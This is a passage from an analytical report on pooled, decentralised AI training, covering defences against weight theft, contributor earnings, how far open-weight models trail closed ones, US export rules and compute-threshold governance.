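They use pipeline parallelism and give each participant only one stage. A thief could still leave and rejoin under different names until he had copied every stage. To prevent this, neighbouring machines keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. Let V be the last matrix of weights in one stage and U the first in the next. The machines choose a random invertible matrix T and make the replacements

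V → VT

U → T⁻¹U

The product is unchanged, since (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU, so the model gives the same answers as before. The machines then discard T.

An example with single numbers shows why this defeats the thief. Suppose V is 6 and U is 2, so their product is 12. Choosing T = 3 changes them to 18 and 2/3, and then choosing T = 1/2 changes them to 9 and 4/3. The product is still 12 each time. A thief who copied V at the start (6) and U after both changes (4/3) would get a product of 8 instead of 12, so the two stages would not work together.

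In tests on two models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes made almost no difference to the models' predictions. A change every 30 seconds added 1.6 per cent to training time. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a model stitched together from stages copied at different times. This took at least 60 per cent of the text needed to train the model from scratch, so stealing it would save less than half the cost of training. These results are encouraging, but the models were tiny by current standards.

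The strength of the defence also depends on how many machines the thief has. If p is the thief's share of all nodes, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and n the number of changes, the chance of collecting the whole model is roughly

without the defence: (pRn)^S

with the defence: (n − 2) × (3pR)^S

A patient thief eventually succeeds unless the defence is used, which forces the thief to have machines in every stage at almost the same time. When all nodes are in use, pR equals the number of machines the thief has divided by the number of stages. The formula gives no assurance once the thief has a third as many machines as there are stages, although it probably exaggerates the danger in small networks. Three machines would reach that limit for a seven-stage model like Pluralis-8B, while a frontier model spread over hundreds of stages would be much safer.

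Pluralis ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B alone, which further protected the model against theft by contributors. But the company also had machines in every other stage, so it could have assembled the complete model itself. A model that nobody can extract needs an organiser that also lacks access to some of the stages.

Even perfectly hidden weights would not fully protect the model's commercial value, because a competitor can buy access to the model and train another one on its answers. This is called distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had to develop defences against it even though they keep their weights private.

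The network would also have to find paying customers. Many would compare its model with the best open-weight model, which any hosting company can offer without having paid for the training. If the network's unextractable model were no better, the network could charge little more than the cost of running it. The scheme can therefore share the profits of a leading model among many contributors, but it doesn't help them finance a model that is still years behind.

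### Whether the result is still open

An unextractable model is neither open-weight nor open-source as *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines those terms, because nobody can download its weights. Long and colleagues note that its code and data can be public, so outsiders could inspect how contributors made it and, with enough computing power, rebuild it.

That would be more than most open-weight developers allow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A researcher studying how training data affects a model might learn more from an unextractable model with public data than from those releases.

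For most users, the weights matter more. Anyone who downloads Covenant-72B can run it on private documents, adapt it and keep it after its developer closes. A user of an unextractable model has to send every question to the network and accept its prices, and could lose the model if enough participants left. Such a model would be more accurately described as a jointly owned closed model, if its contributors really own it.

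### What a contributor could earn

Prices in the ordinary rental market limit what a pooled project can sensibly pay. In late November 2026 a B300, one of Nvidia's newest datacenter GPUs, rented for $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In ordinary training arithmetic it has about the same rated speed as a B200. The comparison with an RTX 4090 gaming card, using the Pluralis-8B run's efficiency for the 4090 and a typical 40 per cent for the B300, is

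B300: 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour

RTX 4090: 1.65 × 10¹⁴ × 0.24 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour

The B300 does about 23 times as much computation as the gaming card, so an hour on the gaming card is worth about 32 cents. If the alternative is H100s at $2.50 an hour, it is worth only 25 cents. Electricity for the PC costs about 7.5 cents an hour. An owner who took part for eight hours a day over 100 days would earn at most about $190 after paying for electricity.

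The true figure would be lower, because the organiser also has costs. Pluralis probably did more than half of the computing for its own run. Pooled training can be cheaper than a datacenter only if owners accept very low pay or contribute for other reasons. Some would, particularly if they already own the card and it would otherwise earn nothing.

But other buyers want the same idle PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two companies that plan to pay owners close to the minimum wage for running small AI models. A single gaming card is unlikely to earn that for long, because the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is slightly more than the hourly rent for a far faster B300.

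The same article mentions Salad, an established platform that lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, about 180 times the number of nodes that contributed to Pluralis-8B. This is the best evidence that payment can attract large numbers of home computers. But the work of running small models for customers divides easily into separate jobs, and a pooled training project would have to pay at least as well as Salad does.

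### How close the centrally trained models are

Companies with their own large budgets have kept open models near the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out.

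| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 | 177 |

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, compared with 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap in development could be longer.

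Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the average gap, and calculates 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another general index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

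Covenant-72B is much further behind. When Covenant AI published it in March 2026, its scores were close to those of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes LLaMA-2-70B as the first open model to approach the frontier, so Meta's model was already somewhat behind the best closed models in 2023.

A competitive open model may need much less compute than the largest frontier runs. Raschka lists Ergo as having 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. If Amazon trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3 8B, the 6ND rule gives

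6 × 5.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 25 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, while the largest frontier runs have probably used more than 10,000 times Covenant-72B's compute. The estimate relies on a guess about the amount of training text and leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have added much more compute. Still, it suggests that pooled training could help keep open models competitive without matching the largest runs. A crowd the size of Folding@home at its peak would have about enough raw computing speed for a run of this size.

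The model's size would still be an obstacle, because training one copy of a 1.1-trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes nearly 18 terabytes of memory, more than ten times what a server with eight B200s has. Covenant-72B's method of giving every node the whole model would need larger nodes, or else the model would have to be split between nodes.

Money is a smaller obstacle than it seems. At the rental prices above, a final training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $21 million to $27 million. Prime Intellect's $130 million would cover that several times over, though developing such a model also requires data, staff and many experiments. A company with that much money can also simply rent one cluster.

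Amazon and Nvidia can also make money from open models without charging for the weights. Amazon rents out computers to people who want to run a model, and Nvidia sells the chips. Moonshot charges for access to its models over the internet, which suits customers who don't have the hardware to run them. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. These companies lose some sales to competitors who host the same weights, but they still release the models.

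### Threats to the supply

Most of the leading open models come from China. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with competing against OpenAI and Anthropic on "far, far fewer resources". This may be partly because Moonshot drew on its competitors' models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that a US official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had since shut Moonshot out. If these reports are right, open models stay close to the frontier partly because they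 learn from closed ones, and better defences against distillation could widen the gap.

Such defences already seem to be causing delays. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that they had held up GLM-5.5, a Z.ai model of about 3 trillion parameters that was due in November 2026. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

A new US rule could do more harm. Chinese labs have avoided restrictions on importing advanced American chips by renting them in other countries' datacenters. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued the rule to stop this, and it took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a datacenter anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Datacenters that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, according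 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule counts computing power as significant if its total processing performance is above 12 million. Each chip adds its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it adds about 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would do 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a fifth of the estimate for Ergo.

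A Chinese lab might try to stay below the limit by spreading a run over several sites linked by the methods developed for pooled training. But the rule adds together the computing power of linked datacenters, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. Lawyers and regulators would have to decide whether this covers sites that exchange compressed updates only once every few hours.

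According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Raschka's gap grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. If Moonshot were the only supplier and each of its models were two months behind at launch, the gap just before the next release would reach eight months with a release every six months, and 14 months with one a year. Other developers would probably prevent the gap from growing that much. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. Both the 14-month and nine-month figures are well short of Covenant-72B's gap.

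Companies could also stop releasing weights to keep more of the income. Mozilla found one sign of commercial pressure in August, when DeepSeek raised its models' output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price increase by a major open-model developer. DeepSeek kept publishing its weights, and higher prices might help it afford to. Mozilla also reported that a large American lab had returned to open weights and that Washington had debated banning them and decided against it.

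Some developers don't depend on sales. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Mozilla presents it as a national model and does not rank it among the leaders, but it is more open than Kimi or Ergo. Taxpayers had already paid for the computers, so the consortium did not need tokens or hidden weights to pay for training.

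## What this means for whether AI stays centralised

Whether AI is centralised depends on which of five powers is meant: owning the hardware, choosing the data and design, admitting participants, holding the weights, or running the finished model. The Swiss consortium, for example, trained its model on central supercomputers but gave away the weights, data and code. With an unextractable model, many owners would share the training, but nobody could take a copy.

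*Distributed and Decentralised Training* defines decentralised training as training with no central coordinating entity. In 2025 it judged that no system had fully achieved this. Its example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, although Prime Intellect approved the participants. Looking separately at each power a coordinator can hold gives a more exact picture.

### Who held which power

| Power | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
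|---|---|---|
| Owning the hardware | Participants with at least eight B200s each | Pluralis supplied about half the computing power, and 176 operators the rest |
| Choosing data and design | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admitting participants | Anyone could register, but a validator chose whose work counted | Pluralis |
| Holding the weights | Every participant, then the public | Pluralis had every part, and each contributor node had one |
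| Running the model | Anyone with enough memory | Possible only with all seven parts |

Covenant AI dispersed the weights most thoroughly. It published intermediate versions as well as the final one, so an outsider with enough hardware can continue training from an earlier version on different text. Running the model takes much less hardware than training it. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 145 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would reduce that to about 36 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop could hold.

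Covenant AI kept control of the design. Lidin and colleagues chose an 80-layer model in the style of Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and an existing collection of web text. They prepared the text and hosted it for participants to download. During the run they extended the learning-rate schedule, reduced the size of each shared update and changed the mixture of text for the final phase. They describe no contributor vote on these choices. Contributors who disagreed could leave, or wait for the weights to be published and start again from those.

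Another party may have had power over the contributors' pay. Sam Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves denied the next day that he could do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The dispute is over whether one person outside the project could cut off its participants' income or Bittensor had dispersed that power.

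Pluralis-8B had more operators and smaller machines, but its organiser kept more control. On 19 May 2026, as the first outsiders were joining, the company supplied 92 per cent of the network's rated computing power, according to the Pluralis dashboard. That share later fell to a little over half. Pluralis also used its Authorizer to control who could join, and it kept the saved copies of the training state. Contributors loaded their own stage of the model from its cloud storage.

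Avraham and colleagues published the software, so another group could organise a training run under different rules. Pluralis has also begun to hand some of its own functions to participants' machines. In Pluralis-13B, a test in September 2026, those machines passed work directly to one another instead of through central programs. Pluralis trained that model on only 62 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as it used for Pluralis-8B.

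Pluralis's website says that models should be "owned by the collective". The company also quotes Pope Leo XIV, for whom justice means asking who has the power to train AI models and who simply has to live with them. The 8B run only partly met that standard, because contributors supplied machines but did not decide what to train. In an earlier essay, Pluralis suggested that somebody with "nothing other than a credible, good idea" could attract enough computing power for a frontier run by offering contributors part of the model. People could then design a model without having the money to train it. So far, the organisers of the large pooled runs have also designed the models.

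### Whether a trailing model can disperse power

An open model can limit what the leading labs can do even if it isn't the best. If a lab raises its prices or cuts off a country, customers can switch to an open model for any work it does well enough. Suppose a company has 100 kinds of task, and the leading closed model can do 95 of them while an open model can do 85. The lab can charge heavily for the ten that only its model can do, but its price for the other 85 can't rise far above the cost of running the open model, plus the trouble of switching.

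This is a good argument for open models, but pooled training deserves little of the credit at present. Customers can already use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three months behind the closed leader, so withdrawing Covenant-72B would probably not affect prices. Pooled training would matter far more if the companies that now release weights stopped doing so. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* makes the same point about the spread of AI capabilities.

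As insurance against that, pooled training doesn't need millions of home computers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, notes that most universities had at best a few hundred GPUs for all their researchers. If 17 universities each lent 200 H100s for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could do

17 × 200 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

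which is roughly the compute estimated for Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Slow links would reduce the total somewhat, and the universities' other research would have to wait. But an alliance of this size is much easier to imagine than a crowd of 50 million gamers, and it would put the choice of data and design in the hands of institutions that don't sell AI.

A trailing model could also be better at particular jobs if it learned from data that the leading labs can't get. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that owners of private conversations or vehicle records might join a run that let them keep the data on their own machines. None of the four large pooled pretraining runs tested this, since they used public text, which any lab can use.

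Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect little change in who has the most power. Before releasing their strongest systems, the leading labs can use them privately to write code and run experiments for the next generation. They can also try far more ideas. Colossus 2, the largest datacenter, could do all the arithmetic in Covenant-72B's three-month training run in about nine minutes. A pooled project that chooses its data poorly may have to wait months for another attempt.

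Sharing a model's weights also doesn't give everyone the same ability to use them. Running many copies of a powerful model takes specialised hardware, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that fast memory alone accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. A small organisation and a cloud company can download the same model, but only the cloud company can run a million copies of it. Even if pooled training gave more people control of the weights, the largest owners of hardware would keep much of their advantage.

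In his case for pooled training, Long argued that the best model will win most of the market. If so, a pooled model that trails the leading labs would do little to restrain them. Usage figures offer some evidence against his view, since eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. However, OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models to save money, so its customers may be more sensitive to price than most.

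The disagreement is largely about how much a lead is worth. In routine office work, a model that is a year behind may be a good substitute, and competition from it would limit the leaders' profits. In weapons research or AI development, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, especially if the leader used it to pull further ahead. So open models could keep improving and give ordinary users more choice, while a few companies still made the most important decisions.

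### The same idea inside large companies

Large companies also have a reason to spread out training, because few places can supply enough electricity. In 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run across multiple sites. Its headline description mentions about a dozen sites, but its worked example uses 23, linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each is near a gas power plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity.

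Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. This is about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4 and 100,000 times that used for Covenant-72B. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch put the largest useful batch at about 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion per update ≈ 1.8 million updates

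100 days / 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

The sites would have to exchange their gradients in about a quarter of a second to lose no more than 5 per cent of the time. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the gradients takes roughly another 200 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

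The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the datacenters, and the run would take at most five days longer than on a single site. Because the sites would synchronise after every step, as GPUs in one building normally do, the company would avoid the loss of quality that comes with the infrequent, heavily compressed updates of most pooled runs.

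The batch size is the least certain number in the calculation, because Epoch extrapolated it from much smaller experiments. A smaller batch would mean more updates and less time for each exchange. Epoch also doubts that these particular power plants could supply so much spare electricity, and cites them only to show that the capacity exists.

Companies have already tried linking datacenters to train models. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby datacenter buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to link large sites in different regions. Epoch still expects companies to choose one big campus where they can, because every additional site requires more permits and engineering and adds more things that can break. But in the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid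 takes over 55 months to process. Linking sites would let the biggest companies keep growing when no single location could supply enough power.

Research on slow connections may help a crowd more than it helps these companies. By Epoch AI's figures, distance delays the companies by at most five days and adds at most 1 per cent to construction costs, so even a perfect method for slow links would save them very little. For a crowd with home connections, such methods turn a run that would take 5,000 years into one that can finish. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have other uses for the research, such as getting more work out of older chips and coping with failures. Better methods therefore narrow the crowd's technical disadvantage, but not the gap in the number of chips.

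### Rules that assume large datacenters

Governments that want to supervise the most powerful models need a way to identify them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that training compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, so a law can require reports or safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both set such thresholds.

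Biden's order, which his successor revoked, also applied to hardware. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, it required reporting for single datacenters with fast internal networks and a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A rule worded this way would not cover a training run spread over many small sites. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement relies on large datacenters, pooled training limits which models regulators can affect.

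In Epoch's 10-gigawatt example of a company's multi-site run, however, each site would be large enough to need reporting on its own under Biden's order. The smallest, at 300 megawatts, would have a peak speed of about 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, six times the order's limit.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that worries about regulators losing track of frontier training runs were overstated, because so few companies own enough hardware for one. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already keep records of how customers use their machines. Large building projects are also hard to hide. Transformer warned that reinforcement learning might weaken these assumptions because it needs less communication between machines. INTELLECT-2 and the run on 14 Macs only partly support this, because both still needed a central trainer and a company's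 pretrained model.

The pooled training runs so far are also well below the level of compute at which regulators have wanted to step in. Biden's order and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Even a 100-day run on a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak would have stayed under that threshold.

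That is less reassuring if capable models need less compute every year. Hyperdimensional argues that any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, the rule catches more small developers. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, increasingly capable models fall below it, because developers also learn to do more with the same compute. The essay's example is 8-billion-parameter models, which matched the original GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months. By the same reasoning, a crowd that never grew could still train a more capable model each year.

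### Safety, liberty and competition

The main safety concern is that nobody might be able to stop a dangerous model. A model can't be recalled once its weights are published, but running it at scale usually takes a datacenter, whose owner can cut off a customer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that a peer-to-peer network that both trains and runs a model might have no such owner and no organisation that could be held responsible for the model.

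The existing runs still depended on central organisers. Pluralis could have ended its run by switching off the first and last stages, and Covenant-72B relied on text hosted by Covenant AI and on Cloudflare's storage. This dependence will disappoint anyone who wants AI without central control, but it also means that a court or regulator would have an identifiable organisation to contact. Handing more control to contributors would make them more independent, but it would also remove a way for outsiders to intervene.

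*Distributed and Decentralised Training* takes no side on whether decentralised AI is good overall, and recommends judging it by the risk that pooled training adds to existing risks. If pooled models stay far behind the frontier and society has time to prepare defences, governments may not need to act. The added risk appears small for now, because anyone can download models much more capable than Covenant-72B. It would grow if pooled models approached the frontier, particularly if other developers had stopped releasing weights by then.

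Closing the gap in the rules to address the safety concern would make supervision more intrusive. Watching a dozen large companies is a limited intrusion. Supervising everyone who might contribute to a pooled run would also cover universities, small businesses and people with a powerful PC at home, and the government would need to know a good deal about what they do with their computers. Hyperdimensional argues that policymakers should start by assuming they do not control AI, and that trying to control it could drive development out of sight, as happened with illegal drugs. The drug comparison fits small models better than frontier ones, which need hardware on a scale that is hard to conceal.

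Strict rules could also protect the leading labs from competition, because a company with thousands of employees can bear the cost of registration and reporting far more easily than a university alliance or a start-up can. Concentration also carries risks, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes wider access to AI as a possible defence against people and countries losing economic and political power to the few who control it.

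In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) takes the enforcement problem more seriously than Heim and Pilz did. Rahman starts from the possibility that new methods will allow frontier-scale training without large datacenters, and argues that regulators must prepare for developers who don't want to comply. Rahman recommends measures including enforcing the rules through whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, and setting thresholds for a cluster's memory and computing power. Whistleblowing and forensic accounting focus on organisations, so they don't require the government to monitor every machine.

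Regulators can still use some of their older tools. Pooled training changes where the chips can be, but it needs at least as many of them as training in one place, so export controls still matter. The American export rule of November 2026 already adds together the computing power of linked datacenters. A domestic rule could similarly apply to whoever organises a large run, wherever the machines are. Such a rule would have covered Covenant AI and Pluralis if their runs had been large enough, and regulators would not have had to monitor the people who lent them computers. It would be much harder to apply to the kind of network Pluralis eventually hopes to build, which would have no central organiser.
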